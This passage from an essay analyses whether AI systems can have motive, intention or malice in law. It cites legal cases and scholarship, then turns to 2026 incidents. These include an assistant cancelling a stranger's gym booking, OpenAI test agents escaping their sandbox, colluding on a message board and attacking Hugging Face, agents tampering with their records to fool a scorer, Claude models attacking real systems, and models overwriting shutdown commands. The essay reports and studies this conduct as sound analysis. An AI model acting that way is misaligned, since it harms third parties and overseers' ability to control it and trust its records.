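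| Discrimination law | Worse treatment because of a characteristic such as sex or race | Yes | The employer's or service provider's, if anyone's |
| Torts of malice | Spite or an improper purpose | Purpose, yes; spite, probably not | That of the official, neighbour or accuser |
| Section 211 of the German Criminal Code | Greed, another base motive, or an aim such as hiding a crime | Aim, yes; greed, in part | The human killer's |

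An objective most easily meets the law's tests when it serves as circumstantial evidence. Even defenders of the rule accept that a motive can help to identify who committed a crime. Suppose two AI agents can edit the hospital's waiting list, one scored on the average wait and the other on how many operating slots it fills. If the hundred-day patient's appointment disappears and nobody knows why, the scores suggest that the first agent removed it. This inference works whether or not we call the score a motive. A court would then want to know who chose the score.

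Courts can treat a crime as more serious at sentencing if it was committed for financial gain. In a 2025 judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal agreed with a trial judge who had put an attempted murder in the category of "very high culpability" because the offender did it for money. A program told to maximise profit also acts for gain, but the money goes to its owner. The statute in Inglis referred to the offender's *belief* that the murder was an act of mercy, so a system that represented a death as the end of someone's suffering would meet part of that test without feeling any compassion. This is theoretical for now, because a court can only sentence someone it has convicted.

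Hate crime laws come in two main forms. In England, a sentence goes up if the offender showed hostility based on the victim's race, religion or certain other characteristics, or if such hostility wholly or partly motivated the offence. An American federal statute covers wilfully injuring someone *because of* characteristics such as race or religion. If someone told a security robot to attack worshippers leaving a mosque, the robot would choose its victims because of their religion, though it might not be hostile to anyone. The relevant hostility would be that of the person who gave the instruction.

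Discrimination law often requires even less. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, a 1990 English case, a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated against him because of his sex. A pricing formula that used the same pension ages would discriminate in the same way. Claims of indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, concern rules that put a group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, whatever anyone's reasons for them. An American claim of disparate treatment, by contrast, requires a discriminatory motive, so the claimant would have to show that the employer had one.

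In the law of civil wrongs, "malice" can cover more than wanting to harm someone for its own sake. In malicious prosecution, it can mean any improper purpose, which is any purpose other than bringing an offender to justice. An agent that reported patients for fraud in order to shorten the list would have such a purpose. In *Hollywood Silver Fox Farm v Emmett* (1936), a landowner fired guns on his own land to stop a neighbour's foxes from breeding, and his purpose helped to make the noise unlawful. If he had used an automatic bird-scarer timed for the breeding season, a court would have examined his purpose in setting it, rather than any purpose of the timer itself.

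Public officials can also be liable for abusing their powers, either by setting out to injure someone or by knowingly exceeding those powers in a way that will probably injure someone. If the hospital is a public body, the spiteful clerk might be liable on the first ground. The booking agent did not set out to injure the patient, so a claim about its cancellation would have to show that an official knew the cancellation was unlawful and likely to do harm.

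### Greed as an element of murder

In German law, a motive can turn one crime into another. Section 211 of the criminal code applies to anyone who kills from a lust to kill, for sexual gratification, or "out of greed or otherwise base motives", in the English version given in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 21 June 1977* (1977). It also applies to killings by certain methods, and to those meant to facilitate or cover up another offence. The penalty is life imprisonment, whereas other intentional killings usually carry five to fifteen years. Ziemann points out that the list of aggravating circumstances is closed, but the code does not say what makes a motive "base".

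German courts largely treat greed as an aim, although the word suggests an emotion. Someone who kills to become richer, for example by inheriting a house or collecting on an insurance policy, kills out of greed. Courts also find greed when a parent kills a child to avoid paying maintenance, because getting rid of a debt has the same economic effect as gaining money. Some scholars disagree. A killer who sincerely believes that the property is already his does not act out of greed. If the killer has several motives, the desire for gain must dominate.

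An AI system could come close to meeting this test. It might calculate that a man's death would release an insurance payment, and kill him for that reason. It would not have to feel anything to meet the test, but it would have no wealth of its own to increase. If an heir sent the system to kill a relative, the heir's greed would make the heir a murderer. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024) explains that a person who uses a robot to commit a crime is generally liable as if they had used a gun, although a robot's act may not fit the definitions of some offences.

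The other base motives are harder to apply to an AI system. German courts ask whether a motive is contemptible by the community's standards, and one sign is a gross disproportion between the killing and the reason for it. A system that let somebody die to improve a statistic would show that disproportion. But the courts also consider the offender's personality, and it is unclear what they would consider in a machine that had never learned to give human life any weight.

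Section 211's provision on covering up another offence fits an AI system best. If an AI agent falsified a patient's record and then switched off the patient's ventilator so that nobody would find out, "to cover it up" would describe its further aim exactly. Section 211 therefore includes both senses of motive, and an objective more easily satisfies the one that concerns aims.

### Intention in the cancelled appointment

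Few crimes mention a motive, but many require an intention. Ashton has adapted the common-law concepts so that a court or an engineer could apply them to an algorithm. An agent *directly intends* a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, its action could cause the result.
- It aims at the result or desires it.

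For systems with no readable score for each outcome, Ashton replaces the last condition with a counterfactual test. Under this test, the agent aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result.

The booking agent directly intended the average to fall to 25 days. It could have left the list alone, it can read the average, it predicted the fall, and we can suppose it would not have cancelled the appointment if doing so would have left the average at 40. But lowering an average is not a crime, so the result that matters is the patient losing the appointment.

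Ashton covers this with a rule about means, under which an agent also intends any result that its action causes and that is *necessary* for the result it directly intends. Removing the patient's name from the list was necessary, but cancelling the appointment was not strictly necessary, because treating the patient that afternoon would also have left an average of 25. Under a literal reading of the rule, then, the agent did not intend the cancellation, because it had a kinder option. It would be better to ask what was necessary to the plan the agent chose, which did require the cancellation.

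The patient may then go a month without seeing a doctor and become seriously ill. The agent needs neither result, so neither is a means. Both could still be *obliquely* intended, the legal term for side effects that a person knows are virtually certain. The standard example is someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance, with no wish to kill the passengers. Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow. The definition excludes side effects the agent was trying to prevent, so a robot surgeon that attempts a desperate operation does not intend the patient's death.

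Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that the system will accept the cancellation. It also estimates that, if the system does, there is a 99% chance the patient will not see a doctor that month and a 30% chance the patient will become seriously ill.

- The chance that the cancellation goes through *and* the patient misses a doctor is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. The American Model Penal Code, which many states have adapted, requires practical certainty that the conduct will cause the result, so 59% is too low.
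- Ashton asks how likely the side effect is if the agent succeeds. The answer is 99%, so the agent obliquely intended that the patient would go without a doctor.
- The illness has a probability of 30% even if the agent succeeds. The agent did not intend it, although a person who knowingly took that risk might be reckless.

Ashton's version seems right, since a bomber should not escape liability because the detonator was unreliable. It is also more practical, because a court could find oblique intent without deciding whether the agent was pursuing a low average, a short list or obedience to the hospital, as long as it was pursuing something and knew what would follow. Ashton expects algorithms to offend more often through side effects than by aiming at a crime.

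But this depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that predicted only the average would make no predictions about doctors or illness, and so could not obliquely intend harm to anyone. A company could prevent its product from having guilty intentions by giving it as little information as possible about patients. Ashton mentions the doctrine of wilful blindness, but a court would have to apply it to the company, because the agent did not choose what to ignore.

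### Crimes defined by a further aim

For some offences, which Ashton calls "why-crimes", the further aim makes the conduct criminal. One is spoofing, in which a trader places a large order to move the market price, profits from the movement and cancels the order before anyone can accept it. Placing and cancelling orders is legal, but American law prohibits bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade goes through.

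Suppose a bank's trading algorithm, trained only to make money, cancels almost every order it places. This does not prove that it is spoofing, because it may have placed the orders to trade and cancelled them when prices moved. A low cancellation rate does not rule out spoofing either, since the algorithm might spoof only in special conditions. Ashton would ask whether the algorithm does worse, by its own objective, when someone accepts an order before it can cancel. If so, the algorithm was aiming to cancel. This is close to a test for motive, and it requires no emotion.

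Ashton also defines *ulterior* intent, which an agent has if it is already committed to a future act under certain conditions and would intend the result when it acted. A booking agent with fixed weights that would cancel any patient who had waited more than 90 days would have this intent even while every patient on the list had waited less than a month. Ashton notes that, oddly, a system committed to an offence in some rare situation might count as attempting it from the day it was switched on, because English law punishes attempts. That seems doubtful, because an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and switching on a booking system would rarely qualify.

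### Agents that do not plan

Ashton's third condition seems to exclude model-free agents, because they make no estimate of what their actions will cause. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that these agents can still act intentionally.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, automatic System 1 thinking from slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Much of what people do is habitual, and we still call it intentional. For example, a woman who drives home from work without thinking about the route still intends to go home.

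Ashton and Franklin then turn to a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts intending a result if they want it, believe that the action might produce it, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning. A model-free agent has a reward, which might stand in for wanting. During training, actions that led to the reward became more likely, which might stand in for acting on a belief. Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be "stretching belief too far", and suggest looking at the agent together with the environment that trained it. To find out what a booking agent of this kind intended, a court would then need the thousands of practice lists on which the agent learned to cancel long waits.

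The law gives some support to the view that a lack of deliberation does not by itself rule out intention. Sleepwalkers can escape conviction because they were unaware of what they were doing, but someone who kills in a sudden loss of temper is still guilty, although provocation reduces the crime.

The comparison with habit is weaker than it looks, though. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the person has a conscious intention now or formed a relevant one in the past. Unlike the driver, who once decided to go home by that road, a model-free agent never decided anything. Treating the reward as the agent's aim is also risky, since models rewarded for correct answers have learned to choose option A instead. The practice lists would show what the company rewarded and which habits resulted, but a court might still have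 to choose between several aims that fit the same habits.

### Hallevy's case for direct liability

If an AI system can have an intention, perhaps it can also commit a crime. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models of liability. Under "perpetration-via-another", the system is an innocent agent, and the person who used it is guilty. Under the "natural-probable-consequence" model, programmers or users are liable for an offence they did not plan but should have foreseen. Under direct liability, the system itself is guilty.

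A crime consists of an external element, such as causing a death, and an internal one, such as intending to cause it. Hallevy argues that any entity that meets both requirements can be directly liable, whether it is a human being, a company or an AI system. A machine can meet the external requirement by moving an arm or sending an order. For the internal one, Hallevy treats knowledge as taking in and processing facts, and intention as having an aim and acting to achieve it, which a programmer can build into a machine. Since the law already punishes companies, Hallevy sees "no substantive legal difference" in punishing AI systems.

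Hallevy accepts that machines lack feelings such as love, hatred and jealousy, and that it may therefore be impossible to convict a machine of the few offences that require them, such as crimes of racial hatred. Hallevy thus agrees about hatred with people who think there is no motive without feeling, but thinks the exception matters little because most offences require only knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

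Even this exception may be too wide, because a hate crime statute that only requires choosing victims by race does not require a feeling. The more serious difficulty is that Hallevy reduces the internal element to information and an aim, while many lawyers think a guilty mind also requires the ability to understand that the act is wrong. Criminal law excuses young children, even though a four-year-old can know that a push will knock a baby over and push for that reason.

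### Abbott and Sarch on punishing AI

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take Hallevy's proposal seriously but reject it. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week in an online market and sent its purchases to a Swiss art gallery. In 2015 it bought ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the drugs.

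The artists behind that program were easy to identify. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, where a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. In such cases, punishing the machine might deter others and express society's condemnation.

One proposal for deciding whether an AI system had a guilty purpose uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. On his account, people who intend a result watch whether they are succeeding and adjust what they do to make the result more likely. So if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, a court could ask whether the car had been steering in ways that made the collision more likely, and whether it would have changed course to keep the collision likely if the pedestrian had moved. The booking agent passes this test if it looks for another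 way to cancel when the screen rejects its request. Similarly, a system would count as knowing a fact if it relies on the fact, affirms it when asked, and changes its plans on learning that it is false.

The main objection is that a machine cannot be culpable. Abbott and Sarch answer that culpability in criminal law is narrower than moral blame. It means behaving with too little regard for interests the law protects, and it depends little on private motives and feelings. A company that learns its waste is poisoning a town's water and carries on shows such disregard through its procedures, even though it feels nothing. An AI system might do the same if its makers programmed it to take account of people's interests and it acted as if those interests hardly counted.

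This answer has the awkward result that a cruder booking agent would be less culpable. If the software company had trained the agent to consider patients' health, cancelling the appointment might show insufficient regard. The agent would have nothing to disregard if the company had never given it any information about health. Critics can also say that "insufficient regard" means something in a person because the person could have cared. Abbott and Sarch are defending a legal label and do not claim that AI systems are morally responsible, so their argument depends on whether the label is worth having.

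They consider several other objections:

- *The blame always belongs to people.* Perhaps a thorough investigation would always find a programmer or manager at fault. Abbott and Sarch reply that this would mean making crimes out of momentary lapses and tiny misjudgements, and letting the police search for them.
- *Punishment would hurt the innocent.* Destroying an expensive system harms an owner who may have done nothing wrong. They answer that fines on companies hurt shareholders and prison sentences hurt prisoners' children, so the problem is not special to AI.
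- *It would not be punishment.* On a standard definition, punishment involves something normally considered unpleasant, and a machine finds nothing unpleasant. They point out that the mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, and that his sentence was still a punishment. They also suggest that switching a system off might set back its interests, in the thin sense in which drought is bad for a plant.

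The last reply is the least convincing. Unlike withholding water from a plant, imprisoning Breivik was a punishment, partly because things could go well or badly for him, whatever he said he wanted.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Punishing AI would require radical changes to the law, might weaken the meaning of a conviction, and could lead people to demand rights for AI systems. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

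### Legal personhood

No court could convict the booking agent today, even if it met these definitions, because an AI system is not a legal person. Ashton points out that this also affects the manager, because in English law someone can be guilty of helping or encouraging a crime only if there is a crime to help with. If the agent's act is not a crime, the manager cannot be an accessory to it, and a court would have to find an offence that the manager committed directly.

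Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, natural features and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies in the state, including courts, to grant or recognise the legal personhood of an AI system. Both statutes settle whether an AI system can be a defendant under state law, but neither addresses whether it can have an aim or an intention.

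A limited liability company may offer a way round software's lack of legal personhood. Abbott and Sarch cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that existing American statutes allow such a company to continue without any human members and to let software direct its activities. The company would be the legal person and could stand trial, although software alone would make its decisions.

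## When harmful optimisation is taken for malice

The patient who had waited a hundred days might care very little whether the booking agent could stand trial. If they learned that the software had gone through five names and removed the person who had waited longest, they might conclude that it had something against them. The spiteful clerk would have removed the same name. Malice here means wanting someone to be harmed for its own sake, which is narrower than some legal senses of the word. Whether an act is evidence of malice depends on what else the agent could have done.

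### A weight for someone else's welfare

Suppose the booking agent has two options. It can cancel the appointment, which brings the average wait down to 25 days and does the patient a harm that we will put at 10. Or it can arrange an extra clinic, which brings the average down to 28 days and harms nobody. The agent scores each option by taking the average wait and the harm, multiplying the harm by a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda), and counting both against the option:

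score = −(average wait) − λ × (harm)

Cancelling scores −25 − 10λ and the clinic scores −28, where the weight λ represents how much the patient's welfare matters to the agent. If λ is 1, a unit of harm counts for as much as a day on the average. If λ is zero, the agent is indifferent to the harm. If λ is positive, the agent cares about the patient's welfare to some degree. If λ is negative, the harm improves the score, so the agent wants it for its own sake.

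The agent cancels whenever −25 − 10λ is greater than −28, which means whenever λ is below 0.3.

| λ | Attitude to the patient | Score for cancelling | Score for the clinic | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Malice | −20 | −28 | Cancels |
| 0 | Indifference | −25 | −28 | Cancels |
| 0.2 | Weak care | −27 | −28 | Cancels |
| 0.5 | Stronger care | −30 | −28 | Arranges the clinic |

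The patient can infer from the cancellation only that the weight was below 0.3. An agent that hated the patient would have cancelled, but so would one that ignored the patient or one that slightly regretted cancelling.

Programmers need not have written λ into the software. For a trained model, λ would summarise how the model chooses, much as we might say that a driver places very little value on other people's safety. Someone who thinks malice requires feeling hatred can accept the arithmetic but deny that a negative weight amounts to malice.

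### What an agent will give up to do harm

If the clinic also brought the average down to 25 days, the two options would differ only in the harm. An agent with a weight below zero would cancel, and one with a weight above zero would arrange the clinic. A cancellation would therefore rule out even weak care. It wouldn't rule out indifference, because an agent with a weight of zero has no reason to prefer either option and might take whichever came first on the screen. We could swap the order of the options and repeat the test. An agent that was in effect tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of cancelling ten times out of ten.

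Making the harmless option slightly more attractive would be better still. If the clinic gave an average of 24 days, an indifferent agent would arrange the clinic. An agent that cancelled would do a day worse on its own target in order to do harm, which it would choose only if its weight λ were below −0.1. In general, if the clinic leaves an average of *w* days, the agent cancels when λ is below (*w* − 25) ÷ 10. We could therefore estimate λ by varying *w* and finding the point at which the agent switches.

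The original list of five patients contained a test of this kind. A clerk who cancelled the 10-day patient would have raised the average by 7.5 days, for no purpose except perhaps to hurt the patient. On the same measure of harm, the clerk's weight would have to be below −0.75 to make that choice. The agent made the only cancellation that helped, as we would expect from an agent with no feelings about anyone on the list.

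The agent also has to know about the harm. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the patient will suffer. Cancelling then scores −25 − 10*p*λ, and the agent cancels when *p*λ is below 0.3. An agent that gave the patient a full weight of 1 would still cancel if it put the chance of harm at 20%. From outside, a mistake about the facts looks the same as not caring. To tell them apart, we could give the agent better evidence that the patient will suffer. An agent that cares should at some point stop cancelling, while an indifferent one has no reason to.

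### How people judge machines that do harm

The patient's suspicion may not be typical, at least when the harm is discrimination. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory explanation for its decision, but did not blame the system more. This may be because people think machines lack the mental capacities needed for prejudice, an explanation the paper takes from earlier work by Bigman and others. It also cites earlier research finding that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and more likely to endorse stereotypes after an algorithm had made an unfair decision.

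The people in these studies were probably right that the machine bore nobody any ill will, but this could lead them to overlook discrimination. Suppose the booking agent gave men's welfare a weight of 1 and women's a weight of 0.2. Offered the clinic with the 28-day average, it would arrange the clinic when the patient was a man and cancel when the patient was a woman. Neither weight is negative, so the system has no malice towards women, yet it treats them worse because they are women. *Blaming Humans and Machines* suggests that people may underreact to algorithmic discrimination, and that it could help make harmful stereotypes seem normal.

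People can also be angry at a machine's indifference. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that moral outrage arises partly because a machine with no understanding of goodness, fairness or justice is making important decisions about people's lives. A human official's mistakes can weigh on the official's conscience. This is an argument, not a measurement of outrage, but it is compatible with the experiments. People might be less angry at the software than they would be at a bigot, and still be angry that anyone put software in charge.

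It is much easier to read a purpose into an agent that finds a way round an obstacle than into a biased ranking. The cases that had people talking about malice in 2026 involved such agents.

### A stranger removed from a waiting list

One of them resembled the hospital example. An Australian man named Andrew had an AI assistant book his gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the assistant whether it could move him to the top. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant found that the gym's system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, pointed out that Andrew had not explicitly approved this and that the assistant could not undo it. The agency treated the case as an example of specification gaming.

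The assistant may not have acted only to put Andrew in first place. According to *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the assistant told Andrew that it had removed the person in first place while testing what it could do. Removing one person would have moved Andrew only from fourth to third, and the assistant would have had to remove three people to put him first. Testing therefore explains what it did rather better than a determination to put him first.

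On either explanation, the assistant gave the stranger's place too little weight or didn't consider it at all. Nothing suggests that it wanted the stranger to miss the class. Removing somebody *below* Andrew on the list, who was not in his way, would have been more worrying.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A far more serious case came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions and broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra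 and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems seem to have had no interest in the company as such, although a company with hundreds of intruders might reasonably think that somebody meant to harm it. OpenAI had unintentionally set many of the agents impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had done it, so they looked for clues about the scoring on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scoring program made no such check, and nothing the agents did there improved their scores.

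The agents' later behaviour is also evidence against malice. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply from 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs and partly because the break-in had produced nothing useful about the scoring. An agent that wanted to damage the company would have had no reason to stop just because the company's files didn't explain the scoring.

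Deciding between indifference and weak care is harder. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. One agent reasoned that the group should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Others declined, and one wrote that what it saw was "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

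If we take these statements at face value, the agents that joined gave other people's interests some weight, but not enough to outweigh a possible pass mark. They would then resemble the booking agent whose weight is 0.2. But a model's written ethical objection, like its other self-reports, may not affect what it does next. The refusals are better evidence than the misgivings because the agents that refused also changed their behaviour.

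Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. These agents sometimes had very little to lose, although the experiments looked generous and the message board's vocabulary encouraged that reading. One agent that was recruiting volunteers told another that it would lose nothing by helping, because the volunteer had already spoiled its chances of a valid score. Helping under those conditions is poor evidence of devotion, just as a cancellation that brings the average down is poor evidence of spite.

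The agents were certainly prepared to deceive. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. This behaviour is strategic, and it is dangerous in a system that people supervise through records. But it doesn't show malice towards OpenAI, just as a student who forges a laboratory notebook to pass a course isn't showing malice towards the university.

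### Anthropic's September assessment

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that the exercises were simulated and had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software where strangers could install it, and used the access this gave it to enter a security company's database.

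In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that description, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no attempt to conceal anything from people, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

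Most of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original records after changing one thing. These are the main results for Claude Mythos 5:

| What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence alone, outside the task | Judged 79% of it to come from real systems; during the task it had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps |
| Strengthened the signs that the target was real | Mentioned the possibility much more often at one of the two points tested, but acted against the target about as often as before |
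| Stated flatly that the target was real | Never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Reminded it which systems were in scope just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The first result rules out simple incompetence, because the model could recognise a real system when it had no task to finish. The second and third are close to the test for the weight λ, because Anthropic was changing the evidence that somebody would come to harm. A wholly indifferent model with no rule about real targets should have carried on even when it was certain of the harm. The stronger signs should have deterred a model that cared a good deal and reasoned fairly. Mythos 5 fitted neither description. It seems to have discounted the harm for as long as it could find a reason to call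 it unreal.

The simple formula treats an agent's beliefs about the harm as independent of what it wants to do, so it can't represent a case where the wants influence the beliefs. In people, we would call this motivated reasoning. Someone who badly wants to drive home may sincerely conclude that three glasses of wine is not very much.

The results also don't show that the model stopped out of concern for anyone. The reminder about scope, which didn't mention victims, was enough on its own to stop the model in nine runs out of ten. Mythos 5 might have been obeying a rule against touching real systems, in which case the experiment measured how much weight it gave that rule rather than the people affected.

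The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It was mainly mistaken about whether it had permission, and it was at fault for hardly ever checking. An unreleased research model kept going after the machine it was meant to attack had shut down. When Anthropic told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. OpenAI similarly found that its agents rarely abandoned tasks that appeared impossible. Some behaviour that looks ruthless may occur because the system has no acceptable way to stop.

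Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it relied on language models to classify most of the results. The reruns also began partway through records that already contained bad behaviour, so a model may simply have continued it. But the company replaced a flattering account with a less flattering one, and it published the Mythos 5 record so that others could check its analysis.

### Separating strategy from error

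Researchers have made similar mistakes before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted every exchange, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. The other researchers had collected impressive anecdotes without checking how often such things would happen by chance.

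Summerfield and colleagues think that much of the evidence for scheming has the same weaknesses. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then gave them an opportunity to disable a safeguard. If a model disables it, the experiment shows what Summerfield and colleagues call a capability, but not a propensity, which is a tendency to do it without that kind of encouragement. They ask researchers to include control conditions, to state in advance what would count against their theories, and to use less mentalistic language where the evidence doesn't warrant it. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

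Reports that models resist being switched off show why experiments need controls. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. This could be self-preservation, but the models had also been told to complete the problems and may have given that instruction priority. Forrester's *Gone Rogue?*, a comment by a consulting firm, takes the second view and attributes the behaviour to flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions.

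The two explanations predict different results. If ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, it should disappear when researchers state that shutting down takes priority over finishing the problems. If self-preservation caused it, models should resist even then, and also when no problems are left. Some models overwrote the shutdown command even after being explicitly told not to, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding. It doesn't establish self-preservation, because training to finish tasks might be strong enough to override a clear instruction to stop. Testing models when no problems are left would be more informative.

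To find out how often such things happen in ordinary use, which experiments can't show, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026) collected conversations with AI systems that people had posted on the social network X. Among more than 183,420 conversations, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. More people using agents for more tasks might explain some of the rest.

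Shaffer Shane and colleagues count an act as scheming only if it is both misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what the user or the company wanted, and covert, meaning that the system conceals it. Their figure of 698 also includes incidents with just one of these properties, which they call "scheming-related", if the evidence scored at least 5 out of 9 on their scale. By this classification, Anthropic's incidents were misaligned but not covert, whereas the actions of the OpenAI agents that altered their records were both.

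An agent that hides what it did usually expected others to object, so concealment suggests that the act was strategic rather than a mistake. It does not show whether the agent was malicious or indifferent, because a system with no ill will also has a reason to hide anything that would lower its score.

### The dispute over "rogue" AI

These incidents led to an argument about whether AI systems had gone "rogue". The most prominent statement on one side was *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026 by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts. The panel's immediate lesson from the Hugging Face incident was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break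 safety instructions and conceal what they do. Its summary of the evidence, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, emphasises that no human directed the individual steps, and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think that this puts the blame in the wrong place. They argue that the system worked as built, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak. They would rather rely on corporate liability than treat misconduct as a technical mystery. They also object to the panel's language. The panel explains in its brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then says that agents "willingly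 took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues read that as attributing a motive.

They are right to be suspicious of that sentence, since some of the sacrifices were so small. But they also say that what agents write reflects only which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context. That doesn't settle what the agents were pursuing. The investigators' best evidence was that hundreds of agents, using different methods, kept looking for ways to deceive the scoring program, rather than that agents wrote about it.

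In July, the writer Eryk Salvaggio had already argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that an earlier report by the panel defined AI in a way that left out its developers, even though the report named design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. In September, in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), Salvaggio applied Dennett's intentional and design stances to language models. Salvaggio finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, provided we also ask where the "trying" came from and what its designers wanted. A company that asks only the first question moves accountability from itself to its machine. But Salvaggio also criticises people who rely on the design stance alone. They treat a language model as completely predictable or its words as meaningless, although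 text that runs a program has effects whatever lies behind it.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a third criticism, about intelligence, in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that a truly general intelligence would notice when a command led to absurd results and ask what the command was for. Language models, which they call "plot extenders", continue along the lines set by the earlier text. On this view, the incidents show the limits of the models' generality, and the danger is real but has nothing to do with rebellion. This fits the effect of momentum in Anthropic's reruns, where a reminder was much less effective after the model had acted for three turns. It fits less well with the agents that refused to join the attack, since they met an established plot and declined to extend it. Archer and Suhendra could answer that refusing was just a different continuation, but then it is hard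 to see what behaviour would count against their theory.

The evidence suggests that the incidents required both company decisions and the models' own tendencies, although people in this dispute often treat the two as rival explanations. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that its public products use, and people choose that setup. But when Anthropic put different models into the same simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That difference must come from what the models had learned. Companies also decide how to train their models, so the difference does not absolve them of responsibility.

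Whether the agents had "goals of their own" depends on what the phrase means. The goal was theirs in the sense that nobody told OpenAI's agents to fool a scoring program, and some left their assigned tasks to work for the group. But fooling the program was still a means of passing a test that OpenAI had set them, which is very different from having the independent ambitions that the word "rogue" suggests.

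### "It only optimised"

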